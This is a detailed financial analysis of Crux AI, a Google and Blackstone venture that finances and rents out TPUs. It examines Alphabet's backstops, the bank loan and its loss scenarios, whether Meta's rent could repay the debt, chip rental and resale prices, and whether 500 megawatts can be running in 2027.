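Google co-owns Crux AI, is its main supplier and guarantees some of its costs. Rijo reports that Alphabet's revenue backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet recorded, included a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI at the end of September. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter excludes contracts that the customer can cancel from the backlog, so Crux AI has committed to buy $16.8 billion of products and services from Google, presumably mostly TPUs. That is about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion.

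The contract is $5.2 billion smaller than the loan. Crux AI may plan to spend the difference on equipment from other makers, or it may have options to order more TPUs, which would not count as backlog until it exercised them. It might also have taken delivery of some chips before the end of September, though that seems less likely because it had launched only three weeks earlier.

A binding order carries some risk for Google too. If Crux AI could not raise enough money, it would still owe Google for the chips. Google would then have to pursue a company it partly owns for payment or sell the chips to someone else. It would find other buyers easily in a shortage, but in a slump it could be unable to sell the chips at the agreed price.

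Alphabet records revenue from TPU hardware when the customer takes control of it, and spreads revenue from installation, support and extended warranties over the period of service. Some of its TPU contracts may include options that it treats as a right to return the goods. If Crux AI had such an option, its banks would be much safer, because they could count on Google to take back chips that nobody else wanted. No such option appears in the published descriptions of the contract.

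Alphabet probably doesn't include Crux AI's $22 billion of debt in its own accounts. It includes another company's debts and results if it directs the activities that matter most to that company's performance. It owns only a minority of Crux AI, so it presumably reports its stake, its sales and its commitments separately.

The promises come to as much as $10 billion, which Sean lists as part of the $27.7 billion in backstops that Alphabet had promised but not yet signed at the end of September. Even if Alphabet eventually had to pay all $10 billion, it could have received more than that, $16.8 billion, from Crux AI for chips. But Google has to pay for making the chips out of that revenue, so a full payout could cost it more than its profit on the sale.

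### How an Alphabet backstop works

Backstops exist because lenders don't trust every tenant. Suppose a developer wants to borrow money to build a data center and lease it to a young AI company for 15 years at $100 million a year. The bank doubts that the tenant will last that long. Alphabet promises to make the lease payments if the tenant defaults, so the bank can rely on Alphabet's credit and lend at a lower interest rate. Sean notes that Alphabet also covers the power bill in some of these deals.

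At the start, Alphabet could have to pay as much as $1.5 billion. That maximum shrinks as the tenant pays its rent, and after three years it is $1.2 billion. If the tenant then defaults, Alphabet has several choices under the terms in Alphabet's June filing:

- It can take over the lease and use the hall for its own computers. It pays $100 million a year but gets a data center that it might have wanted anyway.
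- It can sublet the hall. If the new tenant pays $80 million a year, Alphabet loses $20 million a year, or $240 million over the remaining 12 years.
- It can end its obligation with a single termination payment, but only under certain conditions or after an agreed period. It may get part of this payment back in cash or shares from the other parties.

Alphabet accounts for these promises as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays what they owe. The most it could have to pay in future, called the notional amount, was $43.8 billion at the end of June, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. Alphabet also estimates what the promises are worth today, given how likely a default is. This fair value was a liability of $815 million in June, or just under two cents per dollar of the notional amount.

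Outsiders can't check that estimate because it rests partly on Alphabet's own assumptions about defaults. In December the estimate was only 0.4 cents per dollar. The liability grew by $746 million over the six months, but Alphabet recorded $77 million of losses on these contracts, so most of the growth probably came from new backstops. If so, either Alphabet considers the new backstops riskier per dollar than the old ones, or their terms expose it to more of the loss.

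In the same filing, Alphabet reported an agreement to provide an estimated $24.1 billion of future backstops for data centers and energy supply. Google and Blackstone had announced their venture six weeks before the end of that quarter, so some of these backstops could have been meant for it, but Alphabet names no beneficiary in the passage.

The September figures don't show whether part of the $10 billion for Crux AI was already counted in June. Promised backstops rose by only $3.6 billion during the quarter, to $27.7 billion, which might suggest that it was. But signed backstops rose by $4.2 billion over the same months, and Alphabet's separate guarantees for power equipment rose from $7.6 billion to $22.8 billion. Some of the promises counted in June could have moved into either category, offsetting the addition of Crux AI to the promised total.

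Alphabet could easily afford the $10 billion alone. It had $242.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A slump in AI would be harder on it, because many tenants could default together, leaving it with many halls to fill when few companies wanted them. Its backstops and power guarantees, including those it had yet to sign, came to $98.5 billion in September. Alphabet warned its shareholders that it might "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

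### The order of losses in numbers

A simplified example shows how much the equity protects the banks. Suppose the owners have paid in the full $5 billion, and Crux AI has borrowed the full $22 billion, spent all $27 billion on chips and repaid nothing. Its customers then leave, and it has to sell the chips.

If the chips have lost 10% of their value, they sell for $24.3 billion. The banks get their $22 billion back, and the owners get the remaining $2.3 billion, less than half of the $5 billion they put in. If the chips have lost 18.5%, the owners have nothing left, and the banks bear any further losses.

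The table repeats the calculation for a $29 billion loan with the same equity, which would buy $34 billion of chips.

| Fall in the chips' value | Owners keep, $22bn loan | Banks lose, $22bn loan | Owners keep, $29bn loan | Banks lose, $29bn loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.3bn | nothing | $1.6bn | nothing |
| 15% | $0.95bn | nothing | nothing | $0.1bn |
| 18.5% | nothing | nothing | nothing | $1.3bn |
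| 30% | nothing | $3.1bn | nothing | $5.2bn |
| 50% | nothing | $8.5bn | nothing | $12bn |

The owners can't lose more than $5 billion with either loan. With the larger one, they own $7 billion more in chips for the same money, so they gain more if the business does well. The banks receive only interest and fees however well the business does, and their losses begin sooner with the larger loan.

The real loan should shrink as customers pay rent and Crux AI repays the banks. The chips will also lose value as they age, so the cushion grows only if the debt falls faster than the chips' value. A drop in resale prices doesn't cost the banks anything while a reliable tenant is still paying, because the banks have no reason to sell the chips.

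If Crux AI fails before its owners have paid in all the equity they promised, the banks will need Blackstone to pay the rest. Suppose Crux AI had borrowed $11 billion and received only $1 billion of equity when it failed. The equity would absorb losses of only about 8% of the $12 billion total, unless the loan contract obliged Blackstone to pay the remainder. Banks usually insist on such a clause, but the terms of this loan are private.

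### What the backstop would change

On Alphabet's usual terms, a backstop pays the landlord and sometimes the power bill, but doesn't repay banks that have lent money for chips. The banks therefore can't count on Alphabet's $10 billion as a cushion on top of the owners' $5 billion.

The backstop could still help those banks indirectly. Suppose the chips have lost 30% of their value and are worth $18.9 billion, but only while they stay installed and running. Without a backstop, a landlord who is owed rent could end the lease. The banks would then have to remove the chips and sell them used, perhaps for $12 billion, and would lose $10 billion. With a backstop, Alphabet would pay the rent and the hall would stay open while the banks looked for another customer. If they found one, they would lose $3.1 billion.

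The $12 billion is an invented figure, since nobody has yet had to sell used TPUs on this scale. In the example, the backstop saves the banks $6.9 billion by avoiding a forced move. The remaining $3.1 billion loss comes from the fall in the chips' value, which the backstop does not affect.

Even the indirect help depends on what Alphabet does after a default. If it takes over the lease, it could leave the banks' TPUs running, and no company knows better how to run them. But it might prefer to use the space and power for its own newer machines. Careful lenders would ask for an agreement in advance on how long their chips could stay. Without one, they might have to remove the chips that secure their loans, even if the landlord was still receiving every payment on time.

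Alphabet could also try to recover from Crux whatever it paid as guarantor, as guarantors usually can. If its claim ranked equally with the banks', the banks would recover less. Lenders often insist that a guarantor wait until they have been paid in full, and the banks had good reason to do so here because Alphabet is also an owner of Crux and its main supplier.

A backstop of this kind would not cover several of the most likely causes of trouble. It would not make up the rent that a customer failed to pay Crux AI, cover the interest on the chip loan, or compensate Blackstone's funds for a loss on their shares. It might also not cover a building that opened late, since a tenant often owes no rent until the landlord hands over the space.

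The amount is also limited. Alphabet's existing backstops have up to 15 years left. Spread evenly over 15 years, $10 billion is about $670 million a year, which would also have to cover energy if the agreement includes it.

The terms for Crux AI could differ, because Alphabet had not signed the Crux AI backstops by the end of September. If it promised to cover the rent that customers owe Crux AI, the banks would benefit directly, since those contracts are part of their security. But Sean describes the signed backstops as agreements with data center providers, and a promise to Crux AI's landlords would fit that pattern.

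### Comparison with the Anthropic loans

More information is public about the notes that Blackstone and Apollo arranged to finance the purchase of TPUs for Anthropic. These appear to be the June financing that BanklessTimes' *Apollo, Blackstone Close $35B Private Credit Deal for Anthropic’s Alphabet Chips* (2026) describes as one of the largest private credit deals ever. BanklessTimes puts the total at $35 billion, and Rallies puts it at $36 billion.

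| | Crux AI loan | Anthropic financing, June |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $22 billion, perhaps rising to $29 billion | $35 billion to $36 billion |
| Lenders | Ten banks, which are bringing in others | Investors in private notes |
| Who rents the chips | Several customers, with Meta likely to take three quarters of the 2027 capacity | Anthropic |
| Interest | Not public | 5.5% to 5.75% for the largest group of investors, 8.5% for those with the weakest claim |
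| Supplier's support | Up to $10 billion of backstops from Alphabet, probably for data center leases | Broadcom absorbs part of the loss if the chips' residual value falls short |

The suppliers cover different risks. If the June investors had counted on the chips being worth $10 billion at the end of the lease, but they turned out to be worth $6 billion, Broadcom would absorb part of the $4 billion shortfall. If Crux AI's chips fell short by the same amount, only the owners' equity would protect its banks, unless Google has made an unreported promise. Broadcom's support is therefore better for a lender whose main fear is that old TPUs will be worth little.

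Crux AI's banks also have the advantage that the owners' $5 billion takes losses first, and that Meta, if it signs, would be a stronger tenant than Anthropic was in June. At the rates on the June notes, interest on $22 billion would cost Crux AI between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion a year. The actual cost could be outside that range, because bank loans and private notes have different buyers and usually different terms.

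The June rates also give some idea of how much more lenders charge when they have little protection against losses. Investors with the weakest claim wanted about three percentage points more than the largest group, even with Broadcom's promise. If Crux AI's banks consider the larger loan noticeably riskier, they can ask for a higher rate on all $29 billion, and the owners would then also pay more for the original $22 billion.

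An even larger financing for Anthropic followed on October 26. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic will lease the hardware from a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only for this deal, and expects the first deliveries in 2027.

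A company of that kind normally has no staff and no other business, so its lenders mainly need to know whether Anthropic will pay. Crux AI, by contrast, has to hire engineers, find sites, open data centers and keep them running before its customers owe it anything. Its banks therefore rely on a new company's ability to operate as well as on its customers' ability to pay.

Blackstone is one of the lenders in the $63 billion financing, with a claim on the rent that Anthropic pays. But its funds are the majority owner of Crux AI, so they would take most of the first $5 billion of Crux AI's losses.

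## Whether the rent will repay the chips

Crux AI can probably repay its loan if Meta pays about $28 billion or more over five years and other customers pay the same rate for the remaining capacity. Rents for comparable Nvidia chips suggest that Meta would pay more than that. Rent after the lease ends is much harder to predict, because the chips will be old and most of them will need a new customer at the same time.

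### The Meta lease

By December 5, neither Meta nor Crux AI had announced signing the five-year, 375-megawatt lease that Faisal described, which is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars.

Long leases of this kind are common, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent. In a typical deal, a laboratory commits for four or five years to a block of 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. The neocloud shows lenders the contract and borrows for the same term. SemiAnalysis says most such projects lock in a yearly percentage return in the teens.

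Meta would rent 375 megawatts, almost four times the larger of those blocks and three quarters of the capacity Crux AI plans to have in 2027. If Meta left, Crux AI would lose about 75% of its rent at once. If fifteen customers each rented 25 megawatts instead, on leases ending in different years, the loss of one would reduce rent by 5% and leave 25 megawatts to fill. A tenant as large as Meta can also bargain for a lower price, since Crux AI has few other ways to fill 375 megawatts quickly.

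In return, the banks need to assess only one main customer, and Meta is a strong one. They have lent against its contracts before. In March, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion, secured by its chips and by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That is at least $2.20 of contracted rent for each dollar borrowed. Crux AI would need about $49 billion of contracts to match that ratio on its $22 billion loan, and Meta's lease may provide only part of that amount.

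The value of a lease also depends on how easily the tenant can leave. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about an agreement to rent computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Three years of payments would total about $45 billion, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. The reports on Meta and Crux AI don't mention an exit clause. If Meta could cancel its lease that easily, the banks would probably give it little weight.

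### What the rent has to cover

Since the loan's terms are private, the calculation starts from assumptions:

- Crux AI borrows the full $22 billion at once and spends it all on the first 500 megawatts.
- It pays 7% interest, the middle of the range on the June notes that financed Anthropic's TPUs.
- It repays the loan in five equal yearly payments, starting a year after the rent begins.

Each payment is then about $5.4 billion, or $10.7 million a megawatt. About $1.5 billion of the first payment is interest, and the rest reduces the debt.

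"Tens of billions" could mean any total from $20 billion up. At $20 billion, Meta would pay $4 billion a year, or about $10.7 million a megawatt. That would cover three quarters of the loan payments, and the tenants of the other 125 megawatts would have to cover the rest. At $30 billion, Meta's rent would cover all of the loan payments, with about $0.6 billion a year left over.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column shows how much rent Meta would have to pay over five years for that rent alone to cover the loan payments due during its lease.

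| Assumption changed | Yearly loan payment | Per megawatt | Total rent needed from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.4bn | $10.7m | $26.8bn |
| Interest at 5% | $5.1bn | $10.2m | $25.4bn |
| Interest at 9% | $5.7bn | $11.3m | $28.3bn |
| Rent starts six months after Crux AI borrows | $5.6bn | $11.1m | $27.8bn |
| Seven years to repay | $4.1bn | $8.2m | $20.4bn, with $7.4bn still owed |
| First 500 megawatts need only $16.3bn of debt | $4.0bn | $7.9m | $19.9bn |

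Raising the interest rate from 5% to 9% increases the yearly payment by only 11%, because most of each payment goes toward the chips. A late start costs Crux AI $770 million in interest for every six months that it has the full loan but no rent. The table assumes that the banks postpone every repayment by the same six months. If they kept the original final date, the payments would rise to about $6.1 billion a year.

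The last row uses the price in Anthropic's proposed package, about $40 million a megawatt, and keeps the same proportion of equity. A $20 billion lease would then just cover the debt.

Crux AI also has to pay for electricity and maintenance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models, estimates the electricity cost by multiplying the chips' power use by 1.3 to 1.5, to allow for cooling and other overhead, and then by the price of electricity. It puts maintenance at 3% of the purchase price a year. If all 500 megawatts reach the computers, the overhead factor is 1.3 and power costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, Crux AI's electricity costs about $0.4 billion a year. Maintenance on $27 billion of equipment costs another $0.8 billion a year.

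Hall space for 500 megawatts adds $0.9 billion a year, at an assumed $150 a month for each kilowatt. That brings running costs to $2.1 billion a year. With the loan payment, Crux AI needs about $7.5 billion a year, or $15 million a megawatt. Meta's share would be $28 billion over five years. If Meta pays for its own electricity, as some large tenants do, Crux AI needs slightly less.

| Meta's total rent | Per year | Per megawatt a year | Needed from each of the other 125 megawatts a year |
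|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $4bn | $10.7m | $27.8m |
| $30bn | $6bn | $16.0m | $11.8m |
| $40bn | $8bn | $21.3m | nothing |

If Meta's rent is $20 billion, other tenants would have to pay more than two and a half times Meta's rate for the same machines, which is hard to believe. Either Meta's rent is higher, or the first stage needs less than $22 billion in borrowing.

These totals are enough to repay the banks but leave nothing for the owners, who have promised $5 billion. To earn 15% a year on all $27 billion, in line with the returns SemiAnalysis describes, Crux AI would need rent of about $20 million a megawatt, assuming the chips are worthless after five years. At that rent, Meta's lease would be worth around $38 billion.

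### What comparable chips rent for

Nobody publishes rents for TPUs under long private contracts, but rents for Nvidia's GPUs give a rough idea of what Crux AI could charge. SemiAnalysis equates one megawatt with about 480 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 racks. At that ratio, Crux AI would cover its costs by charging $15 million a megawatt each year, equivalent to renting out each GPU for about $3.60 an hour. To also earn a 15% return, it would have to charge $20 million, equivalent to about $4.80 an hour.

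Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collects prices that cloud companies post online. In early November, the median hourly price of a B300, the GPU in those racks, was $5.02 with a reservation and $9.32 without one (on demand). If a megawatt of TPUs earned as much as a megawatt of B300s at the reserved price, Crux AI would cover its costs with room for a normal profit.

But a customer taking 375 megawatts for five years would expect a discount from a posted price. Sarı's index also leaves out privately negotiated contracts like Meta's. TPUs might also rent for less per megawatt, because fewer customers have software ready for them.

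Large private contracts have been signed at higher rates. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Root (2026), in *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX*. That is about $8,400 a month for each GPU, or $11.50 an hour. Root calculates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,800 a month for each of 325,000 GPUs, or a little over $5 an hour. (Root gives Anthropic's monthly bill as $1.5 billion, but $3,800 fits the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's filing.)

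Both rates are above the $3.60 that Crux AI needs. But the contracts are shorter than Meta's, and both customers can end them early, in Google's case after December 2026. Customers normally pay more for that flexibility. The two batches may also contain different GPUs, so the gap between the rates could reflect the hardware as well as rising prices.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data center pays for itself in about a year at the on-demand rents of October 2025, with a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs priced at about $3 million. Crux AI would need about four and a half years to recover $27 billion, before interest, if all 500 megawatts earned rent at the rate of a $30 billion Meta lease. On-demand rent is the highest in the market, but an owner earns it only while somebody is renting. Under a lease like Meta's, Crux AI would accept a lower rent in exchange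 for five years of certain income.

### How much rents move

Most of the evidence for caution comes from 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reported that the hourly rent of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the previous generation, had fallen 64%, from $8 to as little as $2.85, after more than 300 providers entered the market. Crosley writes for a company that sells data center services, and the same article cites an index that fell only 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The larger figure probably compares an unusually high posted price with some of the lowest, but both measures show that new supply can push rents down quickly.

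The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out and checks their answers against actual transactions. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

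Rental prices for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz, an investor who follows a different index, reported that the price of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The shortage lasted into the autumn. Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

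The level of rents is harder to establish than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If B300 customers also pay about 22% less than the advertised price, the $5.02 reservation price becomes roughly $3.90, which is still slightly above what Crux AI needs to cover its costs.

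In the week to November 28, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A fixed five-year rent would protect Crux AI's income from Meta against such swings, but it would also stop Crux AI from raising Meta's rent if the shortage got worse.

### How fast AI chips lose earning power

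A chip can lose earning power while it still works. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and handles a million requests in that time. A new one rents for $3 an hour and handles two million, which works out to $1.50 per million. Customers who can get the new chip will pay no more than $1.50 an hour for the old one. If the new chips are sold out, customers may keep paying $2 or more for the old one, as has happened with the H100.

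Google releases TPUs fast enough to make this a real concern. On November 9 it introduced the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, bringing the number of new TPU systems to four in one year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). All four belong to the eighth generation, so a new one doesn't make the last obsolete. But Google Cloud also rents out TPUs, and whenever it has newer ones, customers can compare them with whatever Crux AI bought in 2027.

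Sarı's posted on-demand prices for November show how rents differ between generations of Nvidia chips, which come out roughly two years apart.

| Chip, newest first | Rent per hour | Share of the next newer chip's rent |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | $7.99 | |
| H100 | $3.92 | 49% |
| A100 | $1.94 | 49% |
| V100 | $0.99 | 51% |

Each step back to older chips roughly halves the rent. Much of that gap exists because newer chips do more work, so a given chip's rent doesn't necessarily halve every two years. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for chips introduced from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For those from before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. So even in a shortage, the oldest chips lost 40% of their rent in two years, while chips up to about six years old kept theirs. The companies and models in the sample change over time, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

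Resale prices are less encouraging. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI systems from discarded GPUs, tracked eBay listings for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026, an A100 cost $1,900, down 84% from its release in May 2020, and a V100 cost $60, down more than 99% from May 2018. It also found that the chips lost value faster as they aged.

At the posted rent of $0.99 an hour, a $60 V100 would earn back its price in less than three days. If that rent were easy to collect, buyers would bid up the price of the chip. Either most of the rent must cover the rest of the server, power and support, or few customers pay the posted rate. Resale prices are therefore a better guide than posted rents to what very old chips are still worth.

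If Crux AI's equipment kept 16% of its price after nearly six years, as the A100 did, $27 billion of it would be worth about $4.3 billion. It may be worth less, because a buyer can put a single used GPU into an ordinary server, while TPUs work in large groups with Google's networking and software. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* says that lenders have no good reference even for what a used GPU will be worth, and that most lend on a five-year template with a backstop.

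Old chips rarely have to be retired because they wear out. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, keep GPUs busy 85% to 94% of the time for five or six years, then use them for lighter work for several more. The study spreads the environmental impact of making the GPUs over ten years. But a public research center can keep slow chips for as long as they are useful, while Crux AI has to find customers who will pay more for them than they cost to run.

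Accountants depreciate a chip by spreading its price over the years its owner expects to use it. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses three years in its worked example, while many cloud companies use six. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts were criticizing the six-year figure as too long in late 2025. For Crux AI, depreciation on $27 billion of equipment would be $9 billion a year over three years or $4.5 billion a year over six. If it rented out all its capacity at the $30 billion rate, it would have about $5.9 billion a year left after running costs. It would therefore report a loss using three years and a profit, before interest, using six, although its cash would be the same either way.

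Rents in 2026 support the longer estimate, but they reflect a severe shortage. The H100's recovery shows that a new generation of chips doesn't automatically make an old one worthless, but it doesn't establish how five-year-old TPUs will fare in 2032, when there may be plenty of newer ones.

### Whether the demand is real

Crux AI told its banks that demand was higher than it had expected. Other sellers' results make that believable. Faisal reports that CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity through 2027 and that Nebius expects to add a gigawatt every year to meet demand. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

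These bookings may overlap, since several sellers can fill their order books with the plans of the same few buyers. Meta rents from CoreWeave and Google Cloud, and in June it signed for about 1.6 gigawatts in Texas and Missouri from Crusoe, a data center company (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). Crux AI's 375 megawatts would be less than a quarter of that. If one of these buyers cut its plans, several neoclouds would have space to fill at the same time.

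Short-term rents are better evidence of need, because customers have little reason to pay for an extra hour of computing they won't use. Those rents were rising in the autumn, so demand in late 2026 looks real, though rising rents can't show whether it will last five years.

Meta has been exploring a cloud business that would rent out its spare computing capacity, and the plan set off wide fears of a glut earlier this year, according to 卞 (2026) in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that the company had too much capacity. He said demand was very strong and Meta could make more money by renting computing out. 卞 takes Meta's later purchases as evidence that Zuckerberg was right.

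Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was in early talks in July to rent computing from Meta for up to $10 billion over two years. At $5 billion a year, Meta would receive more than it would pay Crux AI annually under a $20 billion lease. The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* describes Meta's planned cloud business as a way to earn money from the $145 billion the company has spent on AI infrastructure.

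Meta could end up with more computing than it needs even if it plans well. It has to order years ahead, before it knows how popular its AI products will be or how much computing each new model will use. It could lose customers if it runs short, so it has reason to order extra. It has also ordered from several suppliers, and data centers are often late. If most of the suppliers deliver on time, Meta will have more than it counted on. Better software could also let it do the same work with fewer chips.

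A surplus of machines at Meta wouldn't reduce the rent Crux AI receives from Meta during a lease that Meta couldn't cancel, but it would give Meta little reason to renew. Meta could also rent out its spare machines, possibly including those it rents from Crux AI, if the lease allows that. SemiAnalysis has already heard of customers dividing up their rented chips and subletting them. If Meta did the same, Crux AI would compete with its largest customer for tenants for its other 125 megawatts.

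### Year six

If Meta's lease starts in 2027, it ends in 2032. With the loan repaid, Crux AI would need only about $4.2 million a megawatt each year to pay its running costs, a little over a quarter of the rent under a $30 billion lease. If rents had fallen to half that level, the full 500 megawatts would still earn about $1.9 billion a year after running costs. If they had fallen by three quarters, they would no longer cover running costs, and the company would do better to switch the chips off.

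Crux AI might switch off its old TPUs early to free up power for new ones, which could earn far more in the same halls. It would have to raise money again to buy them, perhaps another $20 billion, and lenders would by then know what the first set had earned.

A loan that outlasts Meta's lease would be much riskier. On the seven-year schedule in the table, Crux AI would still owe $7.4 billion when Meta left and have to pay $4.1 billion in each of the next two years. The $1.9 billion it could earn at half the old rent wouldn't be enough. Even with every megawatt rented, Crux AI would miss a payment if rents fell more than about a fifth from the $30 billion rate, unless it had saved money during the lease or its owners put in more.

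## Whether 500 megawatts can be running in 2027

Crux AI will probably have a large part of its 500 megawatts running by the end of 2027, but the chance of reaching the full amount is closer to even. It has about 13 months left, and a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of the first stage must go into buildings that were already under construction by autumn 2026 or sites that already have electricity. Crux AI has not said how much of either it has.

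### Two targets

Blackstone's launch release gave only one target, the first 500 megawatts in 2027. Crux AI's website gives a higher one, adding 2 gigawatts a year from the second half of 2027. The company hasn't explained how the two targets relate.

At 2 gigawatts a year, Crux AI would add about 167 megawatts a month. Starting at that pace on July 1 would give it 1,000 megawatts by the end of December, twice what Blackstone promised, while starting on October 1 would give it 500. So the two targets are consistent only if Crux AI starts late in the year or builds up to that pace slowly. ServerNews reported 2 gigawatts as the company's eventual size, which is much less than adding 2 gigawatts every year.

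Adding 2 gigawatts a year would be a lot for one new company. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a study based on weekly satellite images, covers 138 projects totaling 9 gigawatts, or 82% of American capacity for 2025. That puts the national total at about 11 gigawatts, so Crux AI would be adding the equivalent of almost a fifth of that each year.

Crux has funding and a deadline for its first 500 megawatts, but it doesn't yet have the money to reach its goal of 2 gigawatts. Its own financing and Anthropic's imply that equipment costs $40 million to $54 million a megawatt, or $80 billion to $108 billion for 2 gigawatts. The enlarged loan and the owners' $5 billion would total $34 billion.

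### The search for sites

Neither the launch release nor the website names a site, and no lease, building permit or power contract for Crux AI has become public since. Most of what outsiders know comes from a September Bloomberg report, which 格隆汇 summarized in three lines of Chinese and The Star's *Data centre backlash slows new cloud venture* (2026) carried at length. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company had mapped 29 possible sites and had already run into trouble in several places.

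One site didn't have the right transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level a building can use. In Texas, a state freeze on new data centers disrupted other plans. The largest setback was near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where Google dropped a plan for the developer Crusoe to build.

Crusoe and Tallgrass, an energy company, began the Wyoming project in July 2025, with 1.8 gigawatts planned and room to grow to 10. Accounts of what went wrong differ. *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that Crusoe stopped work in June after failing to win customers, including Google. *Google And Blackstone JV Faces Delays On Data Center Projects* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Crusoe stopped at the customer's request and that Google took over the project a month later. Bloomberg's sources said that Google had lost confidence in Crusoe's ability to deliver and was applying for permits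 again. Local officials told residents to expect a smaller project.

In November, Crusoe announced that it had sold the site to Google and had finished choosing the location, getting approvals and planning the power supply. Both versions could be true, since a smaller or redesigned project may need new permits even if the old one had them. *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (Авдеев, 2026) reports that Google also confirmed a $17 billion long-term investment in its first Wyoming data center, near Cheyenne.

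Crux AI can't safely count on the Wyoming site for its first stage. Google may still let Crux AI use part of the site, but Google's purchase makes that less certain. Even with access, if Google was still seeking permits in September, a 12-month build could not finish before the last quarter of 2027.

In response to the Bloomberg report, chief executive Treynor Sloss said Crux AI was "fully on track to deliver on our 500MW target in 2027". He added that sites commonly progress at different speeds, that the company had planned for this, and that it was looking at more sites because demand was higher than expected. That approach is reasonable, but he did not say how many megawatts were under lease or under construction, which would settle whether the target can be met.

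The banks' $22 billion loan offers some indirect support for him. News of it came a week after the report of delays, and banks lending that much would normally insist on seeing the list of sites. They may have been satisfied with what they saw, but they may also have protected themselves by agreeing to release money only as each hall opens.

### What must be ready before Crux AI can charge rent

A customer can't use a megawatt of TPUs until seven steps are finished. Several can happen at the same time, so the total time depends on the slowest of those and on the steps that have to wait for it.

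Firm figures exist for only some of the steps. The Bloomberg report cites a McKinsey estimate that builders wait almost a year for transformers and similar equipment. TMIA, a market research firm that tracks 777 large data centers, says one typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Some small projects are faster. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a 60-megawatt data center that the developer plans to build in under eight months. The table's times for the grid, the network and testing are rough industry norms.

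| Step | Usual time | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months, or over a year where neighbors object | Nothing |
| Grid connection or on-site power | Often several years for a large new connection | Site and utility approval |
| Transformers and switchgear | Almost a year from the order | A design, though developers often order early |
| Building and cooling | 12 to 18 months, under 8 for the fastest small projects | Permits |
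| TPU deliveries | Not public | Google's allocation |
| Network | Weeks inside a finished hall, longer if the site needs new fiber lines | Building and chips |
| Testing | Weeks to a few months for each hall | Everything else |

If Crux AI needs two months to install and test the machines in a hall, it must have the hall, with power and cooling, by the end of October 2027 to start charging rent by the end of that year. A 12-month build would have to start by the end of October 2026, and an 18-month build by the end of April 2026, which was before Google and Blackstone announced the venture.

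Crux AI therefore has to take over buildings that someone else started. That fits the reports in May that the partners had already picked out data centers, some under construction. It also explains why the partners could not use a site with the wrong transformers. If Crux AI ordered new transformers in December 2026, they would arrive around November 2027, and electricians would still have to connect them.

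Connecting to the grid is the slowest step for a site built from scratch, and it takes too long for almost any such site to be running in 2027. Where power is already connected, the date depends on the transformers and the building. The chips and network equipment come later and should take less time, provided Google delivers.

The quickest option left is a site that already has electricity and needs only a building or a refit. On December 1 Hut 8, a data center company, signed a lease for a project using about 200 megawatts of utility capacity that is already connected and live. Hut 8 aims to finish the project in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. Two and a half sites like that would house Crux AI's first stage, and Crux AI could sign for them as late as spring 2027 and still have a chance of running 500 megawatts that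 year.

Hut 8 has yet to meet that date, though, and this is the first project it is building in-house. An unnamed AI developer has committed $7.2 billion over 18 years for the space. Crux AI must compete with such tenants for every site with live power.

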